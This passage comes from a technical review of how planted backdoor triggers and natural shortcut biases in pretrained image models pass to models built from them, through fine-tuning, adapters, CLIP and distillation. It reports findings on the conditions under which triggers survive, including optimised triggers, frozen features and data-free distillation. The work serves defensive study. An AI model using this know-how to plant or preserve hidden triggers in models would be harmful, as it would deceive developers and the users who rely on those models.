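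Whether the developer replaces the last layer matters at least as much. Min and colleagues compared several ways of retraining a CIFAR-10 model on clean images of the same ten classes. These are their targeted ASRs for a patch planted with false labels in 1% and 0.5% of the training images:

| Retraining on clean images | ASR, 1% patched | ASR, 0.5% patched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Old last layer only | 100% | 100% |
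| All layers, starting from the old last layer | 99.83% | 99.07% |
| All layers, starting from a new random last layer | 16.72% | 79.32% |
| All except a new random last layer, which stays fixed | 3.18% | 7.41% |

Keeping the old last layer seems to limit how much the features change. A tampered model already classifies clean images correctly, so its errors are close to zero, and the size of each training step is proportional to the error. A new random last layer makes large errors at first, so training makes large corrections to the earlier layers. Min and colleagues add that an old last layer may itself restrict how far the features can move.

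An inheritance experiment always replaces the last layer, so it resembles the fourth row more than the third. This may be why fine-tuning looks weak in much of the research on defences, which often keeps the original task, but more effective in transfer. Replacing the last layer does not always remove the effect, though, since most of it survived in the fourth row at the lower planting rate.

The number of layers trained should matter too, but there is little evidence on this for planted patches. For the stamped X-rays, where the new data contained the cue, Muhumuza and Kalenzi also tried training only the last two transformer layers and the classifier. This made almost no difference. The stamped corner drew attention in 122 of the 123 images, compared with 121 when they trained all layers.

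### Source models pretrained without labels

Many source models now come from self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels. Three of the methods that Saha and colleagues tested, called MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, train a network to give similar features to different crops of the same picture. With a patch on half the images of one class, they trained a new last layer on a small set of clean labelled images. Its task had the same 100 classes as the pretraining images. They then counted how many of the roughly 4,950 patched test images from other classes went to the patched class. The averages over ten pairs of patch and class were:

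| Method | Clean source, 1% of labels | Patched source, 1% of labels | Clean source, 10% of labels | Patched source, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 19 | 606 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 17 | 1,872 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 14 | 1,491 |

With 1% of the labels, BYOL has a targeted ASR of about 29%, against 0.3% for the control. During pretraining, the network learned from pictures of the target class that contained the patch, but no label linked the patch to the class. The new last layer then connected the learned features to the class label.

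Training the last layer on ten times as much clean data made the effect larger for all three methods. We would expect the effect to shrink if more clean data gradually removed the sensitivity to the patch. It probably grew because a better-trained last layer identifies the features of the patched class more accurately, and the patch produces some of those features. A developer with frozen features can't count on more new data to solve the problem.

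The pretraining method mattered a great deal. Two older methods, which teach a network to reassemble shuffled pictures or recognise how far a picture has been rotated, increased false positives only slightly, from 47 to 58 and from 49 to 63. Saha and colleagues suggest that matching crops encourages a network to detect the patch, because a fixed pattern is easy for two crops to share. Consistent with this, the MoCo v2 average fell from 461 to 52 when they let the patch appear in only one of the two crops. The older methods also produced much poorer features, with about 20% accuracy on clean images, so they may have been worse at learning anything about the class.

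With a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, the average rose only from 13 to 82. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for this model because training only a new last layer worked poorly. They point out that either the pretraining method or the fine-tuning could explain the small effect, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

Sha and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they adapted the same self-supervised network both ways. An attack had tampered with the network directly, which produces a much stronger effect than patching some of the pretraining images. When they moved it from CIFAR-10 to STL10 and trained only the new classifier, the targeted ASR was 0.998. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 0.127 after one pass, close to chance for ten classes. But freezing the features didn't always preserve the effect. From STL10 to CIFAR-10,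 the ASR was 0.002 even though they trained only the classifier.

### From classification to object detection

Developers also adapt pretrained classifiers to other tasks, such as object detection, in which a model draws a labelled box around each object. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, planted an ordinary patch in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of ImageNet's training images and labelled them all "banana". The resulting classifiers had targeted ASRs of 81.75%, 99.22% and 99.99%. Liu and colleagues then froze these networks and trained detectors on top of them. The detectors drew a false banana box around the patch in 0.01%, 0.01% and 0.03% of patched images.

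So a patch that has a very strong effect in the source model can have almost no effect on the downstream ASR, even with frozen features. But the ASR counts only one type of error, so the patch could have made the detector miss or mislabel real objects without raising it. Comparing average precision, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, with and without the patch would reveal such errors, but the published values are for clean images only.

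Liu and colleagues designed a trigger to survive the change of task, and it reached an ASR of 88.20% with a frozen network. Here too, most of the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the later stages of the network, with the ASR falling below 20% after six passes.

### Adapters, prompts and CLIP

For very large models, developers often avoid both standard methods and train a small number of added weights instead. A common choice is LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

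$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin matrices have 8 columns and 8 rows, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that, in language models, LoRA often preserves more of a planted trigger's effect than full fine-tuning does. The paper also notes evidence that LoRA can forget other pretrained knowledge, which counts against the usual explanation that it adds too few weights to express the necessary change.

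It distinguishes two ways an adapter might suppress a trigger. The adapter could cancel the part of $W$ that responds to the trigger, which is difficult when nobody knows what the trigger is. Or it could strengthen the evidence for the correct answer until the trigger no longer outweighs it, as when the patched aeroplane was classified as an aeroplane again once the first weight passed 3. The second method needs only clean data, but it leaves the response to the trigger in place. It is an open question whether an image classifier with LoRA would keep a yellow-square shortcut in the same way, but the result would probably fall somewhere between frozen features and full fine-tuning.

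The effect of fine-tuning can depend heavily on the trigger, as experiments on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, show. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a whole tampered CLIP model on clean data. The targeted ASR of a plain patch fell from 96.51% to 43.52%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. For a trigger that an attacker had optimised, it fell only from 98.81% to 95.68%. Captions still defined the classes, so the developer had no new last layer to train.

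*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result when a new last layer replaced the captions. With CLIP's features frozen, the targeted ASR of a plain patch fell from 82.69% to 3.05%, while that of an optimised trigger stayed at 99.70%. The 3.05% counts only images classified as bananas, the attacker's chosen class, and leaves out any other errors the patch caused, so the drop may not contradict the finding that frozen features preserve sensitivity. The optimised trigger probably survived because its features resembled those of real bananas, so a layer trained on real bananas classified the triggered images as bananas too.

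The same paper measures the disturbance directly. It takes the cosine similarity between the features of an image with and without the trigger,

$$\cos\big(h(x),\, h(T(x))\big),$$

which is 1 if the trigger doesn't change the direction of the features and lower the more it does. This would be a useful addition to an inheritance experiment, because it needs no new last layer and therefore doesn't depend on that layer's random starting weights. Comparing it in the patched and clean source models, before and after full fine-tuning, would show whether the features had stopped responding to the patch or the last layer had merely stopped acting on the response. A low similarity alone doesn't mean that answers will change, since the features may move in a direction that the new task doesn't use.

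Zhang, He and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which leaves the network fixed and trains a few extra inputs to its layers. The ordinary form of this method didn't protect the model against an optimised trigger. They explain that the prompts can't learn to suppress the trigger from clean images, which is also true of a new last layer trained on frozen features.

Another kind of visual prompt is a trained border of pixels around each image. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BADBONE*, used such borders to adapt ResNet-50 models to CIFAR-10 and measured a targeted ASR of 98.66% with a tampered source, against 12.44% with a clean one. Because they tampered with the source specifically to affect prompted models, the result shows that a strong effect can survive prompting, but not that an ordinary planted patch would survive as well. In an untargeted version, the tampered model misclassified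 94.88% of patched images and the clean one 49.20%. The patch had little effect on the clean prompted model's error rate, which was 48.42% without it (51.58% accuracy).

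## Testing inheritance through distillation

The downstream models described so far all start from the source model's weights. In *knowledge distillation*, a new model called the *student* starts from random weights and learns to match the output probabilities of a trained model, the *teacher*. Developers mostly use distillation to replace a large network with a smaller and faster one, which can have a different design. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so it can inherit the teacher's sensitivity to a patch only through the teacher's outputs.

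### The distillation loss

A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class before it converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation usually makes these probabilities more even by dividing the scores by a *temperature* $\tau$:

$$p_i^{\tau} = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

Suppose a teacher scores a picture of a beagle at 10 for "beagle", 6 for "foxhound" and 0 for "ship". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and almost zero. At a temperature of 5, they are 63%, 28% and 9%. The label only identifies the dog as a beagle, but the softened probabilities also show that the teacher scores the picture much higher for "foxhound" than for "ship".

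In the form that Wang and Zhao use, the student's loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\, p_S) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}).$$

CE is the ordinary classification loss, which compares the student's probabilities $p_S$ with the correct label $y$. KL measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, $p_T^\tau$, and is zero when they match. The mixing weight $\alpha$ sets the teacher's influence, from 0 (labels only) to 1 (teacher only). A higher temperature shrinks the teacher's part of each training step, and the factor $\tau^2$ compensates for this.

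### What changes in the patch experiment

The experimenter plants the patch in one teacher's training images and trains a second teacher without it, then distills each teacher into its own student. The two students have the same architecture and starting weights, and train on the same clean images. The ASR difference is the ASR of the patched teacher's student minus that of the clean teacher's student. If the students keep the teachers' classes, "dog" is still a possible output, so the experimenter can also measure a targeted score.

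A student trained only on labels would be a poor control, because soft probabilities affect training even when they contain no information. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) tested a teacher that gave every class equal probability. This uniform teacher often improved accuracy and loss more than a real one did. Comparing two students that both had real teachers removes most of this effect.

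The distillation images must also be free of the patch, or the student could learn the shortcut directly from them. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) reports that the test accuracy of simple distillation methods fell to nearly random when the distillation data contained a misleading correlation. According to *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), students in many cases relied on such correlations more than their teachers did. Reliance on a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the student inherited it, unless the experimenter knows that the distillation data did not contain it.

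### Why ordinary triggers mostly fail to pass

The published test most similar to one with a yellow square on ImageNet found almost no transfer. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet with a patch and false labels, and it reached a targeted ASR of 99.11%. They then distilled it into a ResNet-18 on clean ImageNet images, and the student's ASR was 0.11%. With a ResNet-18 teacher and a narrower student, the teacher's ASR was 99% and the student's was 0.12%. Three other triggers also scored below 1% in every student. Of these, a trigger that imitated reflections in glass scored highest, at 0.80% and 0.98%, possibly because ordinary photographs also contain some reflections.

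*INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) compared four less visible triggers on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The teachers' targeted attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 78.6% to 99.1%. Some students had a different network design, learned from a different image collection or had a slightly different task. The students' ASRs averaged 1.4% and never exceeded 3.5%. The CIFAR-10 teachers were about 86% accurate, and a student with the same accuracy and evenly spread errors would put about 1.6% of images in any one wrong class. The students' ASRs are therefore about what we would expect if they had ignored the triggers.

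These are all targeted scores, so they don't rule out other errors caused by the triggers.

The linear classifier helps explain the failure. If $w_T$ and $w_S$ are the teacher's and student's weights, and the student learns only from the teacher at a temperature of 1, each step is

$$w_S \leftarrow w_S - \eta\,\big(\sigma(w_S^\top x_i) - \sigma(w_T^\top x_i)\big)\,x_i.$$

Distillation trains the student on the teacher's probability instead of the label, but training still can't change the response to a patch at right angles to every training image. A fine-tuned model therefore keeps the source model's response. A student starts with random weights, so its response stays random and unrelated to the teacher's.

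A student that matches the teacher's answers on every image will also match its response to any direction that those images contain. More varied images therefore transfer more of the teacher's behaviour, whereas in fine-tuning they give training more opportunity to change what the model inherited. The match is less exact in deep networks, but there too, a teacher that behaves normally on clean images gives the student very little information about how it would respond to a patch.

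Triggers that already occur in clean images behave differently. Liu, Yi and colleagues proposed high image variance, roughly meaning strong contrast, as a trigger, and every large collection has some high-contrast pictures. A tampered teacher misclassifies those pictures during distillation, so the student learns to do the same. In the version with false labels, the students' ASR was at least 99% in six of seven tests and 85.3% in the other. The paper's summary figure is over 98%. Lee and colleagues also tested naturally occurring cues, and the ASR of their ImageNet students was between 94.8% and 99.0%.

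Tests with a yellow square may therefore underestimate how easily a natural shortcut passes through distillation, since clean photographs contain plenty of grass. The comparison is inexact, because the tampered teachers gave plainly wrong answers on images with the natural trigger, whereas a teacher that relies on grass usually labels a cow in a field correctly. Its reliance would show up mainly in its errors on other animals and in small differences between its probabilities.

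### Distillation without the original images

The teacher's training data may be private, so developers sometimes use *data-free* distillation methods, which rely on synthetic or unrelated images. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that these methods can pass on triggers that distillation with clean images does not. They trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different trigger, and trained the students only on the teachers' outputs. When they used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, none of the triggers passed to the students. With three data-free methods, between three and eight of the ten triggers passed with an ASR above 90%.

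Two of these methods generate synthetic images by searching for pictures on which the teacher $T$ and the student $S$ disagree most:

$$\max_x\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big).$$

At first, the teacher responds strongly to the trigger and the student doesn't, so they disagree sharply on images containing something like the trigger. The search for disagreement can therefore recreate part of the trigger unintentionally. Hong and colleagues checked this with a score that separates triggered images from clean ones very well, and some of the synthetic images scored like triggered ones.

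The third method uses crops from a single unrelated picture. The crops are chosen without the teacher and don't contain the trigger, yet some triggers still passed to the student. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's outputs alone can be enough. One possible reason is that a crop of an edge or a texture has no correct class, so the teacher's output depends on whichever features the crop activates. These could include features that also respond to the trigger.

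An inheritance experiment should therefore report the source of the distillation images along with the ASR. If the images are synthetic, the control student needs its own set, generated from the clean teacher by the same method. Otherwise it might learn from images that the patched teacher helped create. Students trained on synthetic images may also be easier to confuse with any patch, another reason to train the control the same way.

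### When the teacher's ordinary answers carry a trace

A student can sometimes inherit sensitivity to a plain patch even when it is distilled on real, clean images. Wang and Zhao planted a white-square trigger in a CIFAR-10 teacher and tested students distilled from it. The square barely affected a benign model, but its attack success rate on the teacher was 98.50%. The rate was 75.26% for a student that learned from the teacher's outputs, 87.49% for one that matched its internal features, and 91.42% for one that matched the relations between images.

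The patch had almost the same ASR in this teacher as in the ImageNet teachers of Lee and colleagues, but the students' ASRs were very different, so a teacher's ASR is a poor predictor of its student's. Wang and Zhao attribute the transfer to slight changes in the tampered teacher's outputs on ordinary images, which the student copies. Consistent with this, the tampered teacher's clean accuracy was 2.7 points below the benign teacher's. A patch experiment could test this explanation by comparing the two teachers' probabilities on the distillation images before training any students.

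In another test with a faint optimised trigger, students of tampered teachers scored between 96.6% and 99.3% across three teacher designs. Students of benign teachers scored between 3.4% and 11.9%, so tampering accounted for about 85 to 96 percentage points.

Wang and Zhao also varied the two settings in the loss, again with an optimised trigger on CIFAR-10:

| Weight on teacher, $\alpha$ (temperature 5) | Student ASR | Temperature, $\tau$ (weight 0.5) | Student ASR |
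|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 1 | 21.1% |
| 0.3 | 86.1% | 3 | 96.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 5 | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 98.7% | 7 | 97.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 9 | 97.1% |

The more the student relied on the teacher's outputs, the more of the trigger's effect it inherited. When those outputs have a weight of only 0.1, the correct labels dominate the loss and largely override the traces of the trigger in the teacher's probabilities. Temperature matters because those traces are mostly in the small probabilities, which are close to zero at a temperature of 1. Clean accuracy stayed between 88% and 91% in all these students, so checking it would not have revealed the difference.

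Other evidence supports the same conclusion about the weight but not about the temperature. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that students that had become measurably more like their teachers often copied the teachers' wrong answers more than their right ones, and that this imbalance grew with the weight on the teacher. But they also found that a higher temperature made students less like their teachers. This difference may arise because their loss leaves out the factor $\tau^2$. At a temperature of 5, leaving it out makes the teacher's term 25 times smaller, which is much like lowering $\alpha$.

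An experimenter who tried only a low weight or a temperature of 1 could miss most of an effect like this one. Testing several values would show whether a small ASR difference reflects the teacher or just the choice of settings, though the difference may be small at every setting. Lee and colleagues' patch failed to pass to the student at a weight of 0.7 and a temperature of 4, well within the range where the optimised trigger passed.

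### Teachers trained with synthetic shortcuts

Researchers studying shortcuts usually test whether a good teacher can keep a student from learning one. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, tested this on the task of detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They added one of three synthetic shortcuts to the student's training images: faint noise, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. The teacher learned from a separate, smaller set of X-rays without the shortcut. The student matched the teacher's predictions at intermediate layers as well as at the output.

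They measured the share of collapsed lungs the model detected with and without the shortcut in the image, then took the gap between the two. When the fixed square was strongly but not perfectly associated with disease, the gap was 0.735 after ordinary training and 0.106 with the clean teacher. Much of this improvement came from matching the teacher's intermediate layers. With a perfect association, the gap was 0.079 when the student matched five intermediate layers and the output, but 0.662 when it matched only the output. Standard distillation uses only the final probabilities, which seem to carry much less information than the intermediate layers about how the teacher reaches its answers.

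Boland and colleagues then put the shortcut into 5%, 10% or 15% of the teacher's images of collapsed lungs and none of its healthy ones. Students did noticeably worse even at 5% when the shortcut was noise or the fixed square, but remained close to a model trained on clean data even at 15% when it was the randomly placed square. A low planting rate in the teacher's data can therefore make students worse, at least when the shortcut is easy to learn.

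This is only indirect evidence of inheritance, because the students' own X-rays also contained the shortcut, at a prevalence of 85%. That prevalence was the same whichever teacher the students had, so the change in the teacher's data probably caused the decline. But the teacher may have passed on the shortcut, or it may just have become worse at discouraging the student from learning it. Repeating the test with clean X-rays for the students would distinguish between these explanations.

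In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) ran that kind of test on internet traffic, using a shortcut the students never saw. Students of shortcut-reliant teachers were more over-confident, with a calibration error 0.0086 higher, but their macro-F1 (classification performance averaged over classes) was unchanged.

Because the ASR counts only changed answers, it can miss an inherited change in confidence. Comparing the two students' probabilities on the same images, with and without the patch, would make the experiment more sensitive to such changes.

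## Checking patch results against natural shortcuts

The patch experiment matters mainly for what it suggests about shortcuts in real datasets, such as backgrounds, objects that often appear together, and a person's gender. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that, unless someone has tampered with the data, natural biases won't look like yellow squares in the corner of each image. They therefore tested more natural cues, first by selecting real photographs to create a bias and then by looking for biases that ImageNet already has.

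### How a yellow square could mislead

The patch looks the same every time, so a network can learn it from relatively few examples. A natural cue that appeared equally often might vary too much for the source model to learn it well, leaving little to inherit. In this respect, patch results probably overstate how much sensitivity to natural shortcuts a model inherits.

The square is also absent from the new data, whereas natural cues such as grass, people and indoor lighting appear in almost any collection of photographs. Training on the new task can therefore change how the model responds to natural cues. If a cue is equally common in every new class, relying on it causes errors in training, which should weaken the response, so the patch result would be too pessimistic. If the cue also predicts the new labels, training may keep or strengthen the response, and the patch result would be too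 optimistic. On the stamped chest X-rays, for example, the attention head that Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied favoured the corner about as often after full fine-tuning as before.

Natural cues also overlap with the features needed for the new task. Hair and skin texture, for example, help with many face tasks and also reveal a good deal about gender. Fine-tuning preserves such features because they are useful, and may preserve misleading associations along with them. A yellow square contains no information about faces, so patch results probably understate how much of a natural shortcut survives fine-tuning.

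The same overlap makes natural cues harder to test. An experimenter can paste a square onto a picture of a dog without changing anything else, but a photograph of a dog with its owner differs from one of a dog alone in many ways besides the owner. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a growing use of generative models to make such changes, for instance by replacing a background or removing a watermark, while keeping the label correct. These edits make natural cues easier to test, although any set of edits covers only some of a dataset's shortcuts.

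### Dogs photographed with people

The first natural cue Salman and colleagues tested was the presence of people. They trained source models to distinguish dogs from cats using MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. In the biased source data, the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. The comparison source data contained no people. They adapted both models on 485 new photographs of cats and 485 of dogs, again without people, and tested them on cats and dogs from the MS-COCO test set.

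The model pretrained on the biased source remained highly sensitive to people, whether its features were frozen or fully fine-tuned. This setup is close to the patch experiment because the cue was absent from the new data, but people vary in appearance and position far more than a yellow square does.

The comparison source model was also slightly sensitive to people, although its training images contained none. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in the photographs were responsible. A dog's lead, for example, could suggest "dog" and tends to appear with a person holding it. Tests of natural cues therefore need a clean-source control as much as patch tests do.

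Salman and colleagues list 1,000 cats and 100 dogs for the comparison source. For the biased source, they list 1,000 cats with people and 4,000 without, and 4,000 dogs with people and 1,000 without. These counts contradict their description and exactly match those in their next experiment, so they are probably a copying error. If the comparison source did have only 100 dogs, the two sources differed in size and balance as well as in the presence of people. A patch experiment avoids this problem because both sources contain the same photographs.

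### Gender as a cue for age

The next experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which older men and younger women are over-represented. Salman and colleagues selected images that strengthened this association, trained a source model to classify faces as young or old, and adapted it to the same task with new faces. These are the numbers of images in each dataset:

| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
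|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Balanced source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| New data, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| New data, 20% men | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| New data, 50% men | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

In the biased source data, 80% of the men were old and 80% of the women were young. Gender therefore predicted age well but imperfectly, unlike a yellow square that appears only on dogs. Gender did not predict age in any of the three new datasets.

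Salman and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between male and female faces. On all three new datasets, the downstream model with the biased source was more sensitive to gender than the one with the balanced source, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning.

The women-only result resembles the patch result, since training only on women gives the model no evidence about men. More surprisingly, training on equal numbers of men and women did not remove the effect of gender, even though adding yellow squares evenly to every new class removed the square's effect under full fine-tuning. Anyone relying on the patch experiment would therefore have overestimated how well balancing works.

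One possible reason is that the network can't easily discard its gender features without losing information about age. Another is that the source and downstream models had the same task, so the source model's features already suited the new data and training may have changed them less. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The results are also shown only in charts without listed values, so we can't say how much of the original bias survived.

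### Cues already present in ImageNet

Salman and colleagues had deliberately strengthened the bias in both of those experiments. To test whether ordinary ImageNet models also pass on their biases, they looked for features strongly associated with one ImageNet class and easy to overlay on other pictures. They chose a chain-link pattern for "chain-link fence", a yellow circle for "tennis ball" and a hat for "cowboy hat". They first checked that each overlay shifted an ImageNet model's predictions on ImageNet pictures, then tried it on models adapted to other datasets.

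This experiment produced the skewed CIFAR-10 predictions that showed why a from-scratch control is not enough. The hat had the same kind of effect as the chain-link pattern and the yellow circle. Salman and colleagues found similar shifts when they put the pattern on images of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the circle on CIFAR-100 images and images of aircraft, birds and scenes.

These results show that models inherit sensitivities from an untampered dataset, but the cues are not shortcuts in the strict sense. A chain-link pattern is part of what defines a chain-link fence, so ImageNet models should recognise it. It is irrelevant only when someone overlays it on an image of something else, such as a frog. Salman and colleagues also chose cues that had a strong effect on the source model. A weak, accidental association, such as between cows and grass, might not transfer as well.

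### Scoring a shift in predictions

The charts compare how often each model predicts each class when the overlay is present. To reduce such a comparison to one number, let $q_k$ be the share of test images that a model assigns to class $k$ without the overlay, and $p_k$ the share with it. The shift is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

Suppose a model assigns 10% of the images to each of ten classes. With a chain-link overlay, it assigns 46% to "ship" and 6% to each of the other nine. Then $D = \frac{1}{2}(0.36 + 9 \times 0.04) = 0.36$, so at least 36% of the answers must have changed.

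More predictions may have changed than $D$ indicates, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If the overlay made the model classify every frog as a ship and every ship as a frog, $D$ would be zero. The score is therefore a poor substitute for an untargeted ASR when labels are available. But it works on unlabelled photographs, and the individual shares show which classes gained predictions.

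An experimenter with several training runs should calculate $D$ for each run and average the results. The class a patch shifts predictions towards can change with the random seed, so averaging the predictions first could make a strong shift towards "ship" in one run and "frog" in another look like a weak shift towards each class.

The comparison with a model trained from scratch shows that pretraining caused the shift, but not which images were responsible. A network pretrained on ImageNet has features for thousands of textures and shapes, and it might react strongly to any large, crisp pattern. Overlaying a pattern of similar size and contrast that matches no ImageNet class would test this. A stricter control would use a source model trained on ImageNet without chain-link fences. Deleting the fence class wouldn't remove them all, because fences also appear behind zoo animals and baseball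 players.

### The watermark as a natural trigger

The natural cue most like a yellow square is the watermark on ImageNet's carton images. Li found that many training images of cartons have Chinese text across the middle, usually naming a carton factory or someone who works there. None of the carton images in the validation set has a watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of them. When Li added a watermark, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points.

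Across all 1,000 classes, the watermark lowered the same network's accuracy by 26.7 points but raised its average predicted probability of "carton" by only 7.6 points. Most of the new errors were probably predictions of other classes. Some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to cartons, since a watermark in the middle of a picture also covers part of the object. We can't subtract that part without a source model that never saw watermarked cartons.

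Newer and larger models were less sensitive to the watermark, but it still affected them. Li tested versions of CLIP trained on web images and captions, without any training on ImageNet, and the watermark still raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Their training images also include watermarked cartons. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) uses the same test and reports that changing the attention mechanism of vision transformers reduced both the overall loss of accuracy and the gain on cartons.

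Li's tests use ImageNet's own classes, so they show sensitivity but not whether a model trained for a new task inherits it. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested inheritance more directly in *Mark My Words*. They added seven random Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters or Arabic numerals to 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how well each output of 20 pretrained networks separated marked pictures from unmarked ones. The Chinese marks had the strongest effect. This is unlikely to be because they covered more of the picture, since all the marks had the same number of symbols and the same font size. The classes that responded to Latin text included "web site" and "book jacket", which naturally contain writing, but those that responded to Chinese text included "broom", "apron" and "safe".

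Bykov and colleagues then froze one of the networks, a DenseNet-161, and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects. Some of the new classes also responded to Chinese watermarks. When the researchers removed the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the watermarks, the new classes responded much less. They could remove up to 10% without significantly lowering accuracy. The inherited sensitivity seems to have depended largely on a few features, much as one would expect for a planted patch. However, they measured changes in class scores, not how many predictions the watermark changed. For full fine-tuning, they cite *DORA* (2022) as showing that watermark sensitivity can persist after fine-tuning on other datasets.

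How the source model was pretrained also matters for natural cues, but not always in the way patch experiments would suggest, because a pretraining method that resists one kind of cue may be vulnerable to another. In *SwordBench* (2026), adding words such as "church" to pictures of other things lowered the accuracy of CLIP and of SigLIP, another model trained on images and captions, but not that of DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The paper suggests that DINOv2 never learns to treat text as a hint. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* reports that models pretrained with labels on the larger version of ImageNet were more likely to keep their gender biases than self-supervised ones. Yet some self-supervised methods were very sensitive to the patches that Saha and colleagues planted.

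### When the new data contain the cue

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied a more common case, where the new data contain the cue and the cue may help predict the new labels. They trained one source model to recognise gender in CelebA and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each model to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images for each. They measured bias as how much higher the false positive rate was for women than for men.

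The model that started from the gender classifier was more biased than each of the other three for only four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags). The choice of source model mattered more when the attribute was strongly associated with gender in the new data, and when it was harder to learn than gender.

The choice of source also mattered more when there were few new images. The gender source and the comparison source led to about the same bias once there were around 512 new images for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags. A patch experiment might not show this trend, because more images without the patch give the model no direct evidence about the patch.

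Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since Salman and colleagues also found inherited bias with full fine-tuning. Their age classifiers even kept some gender bias after training on 10,000 balanced faces, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed for eyebags.

Several other differences could account for this. Salman and colleagues used a ResNet-18, which had kept more of the yellow square's effect than the other designs they tried, while Wang and Russakovsky used a ResNet-50. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for the best step size and weight decay. In their patch experiments, Salman and colleagues reused their settings for frozen features, and for the faces they fixed one set in advance. The source model in the age experiment had also already learned the new task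 with gender as a cue, whereas the gender classifier had learned about gender but not eyebags.

The more practical disagreement is over how easily a developer can correct the bias. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with MoCo, a self-supervised source model, on data in which only 20% of the people with eyebags were women. They changed this share in the fine-tuning data, either by collecting different images or by reweighting the existing ones, but left it unchanged in the test data. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

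| Share of women among people with eyebags | AUC, new images | Bias, new images | AUC, reweighted | Bias, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (unchanged) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Negative values mean that the model wrongly detected eyebags more often in men. Collecting different images to move the share from 20% to 30% removed about 40% of the bias without reducing accuracy. Making the same change by only reweighting the existing images removed about a quarter of the bias and reduced accuracy very little. On MS-COCO photographs of chairs, a similar change from 20% to 40% reduced the bias from −0.024 to −0.002 without lowering the AUC of 0.84.

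This is useful evidence that a developer can reduce bias without replacing the source model. But these figures measure total bias, including any the model learned from the new data. With 80% of the eyebags on men, even a model with no pretraining could learn to use gender. Weakening that association may have reduced the newly learned bias while leaving much of the inherited bias in place. Separating the two would require comparing models from biased and unbiased sources at each share, as Salman and colleagues did with their balanced faces.

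Wang and Russakovsky also tested a bias that a patch can't imitate, which models inherit when the source model has seen too few examples of some versions of an object. They fine-tuned models on 128 household-object pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. On Dollar Street test images, accuracy was 8.4% with a source model trained on ImageNet and 13.1% with one trained on a more diverse dataset. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20% increased the ImageNet-based model's accuracy to 21.7%. This small change to the fine-tuning data helped more than switching to the more diverse source model, though accuracy was poor in every case.

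### Social bias in CLIP

Ramos and colleagues found no consistent relation between social bias in CLIP before and after adaptation, which seems at first to contradict the idea that models inherit bias. For this part of the study, they chose ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They froze each one and trained a small connector between it and a frozen language model, so that the combined system could answer questions about images and write captions.

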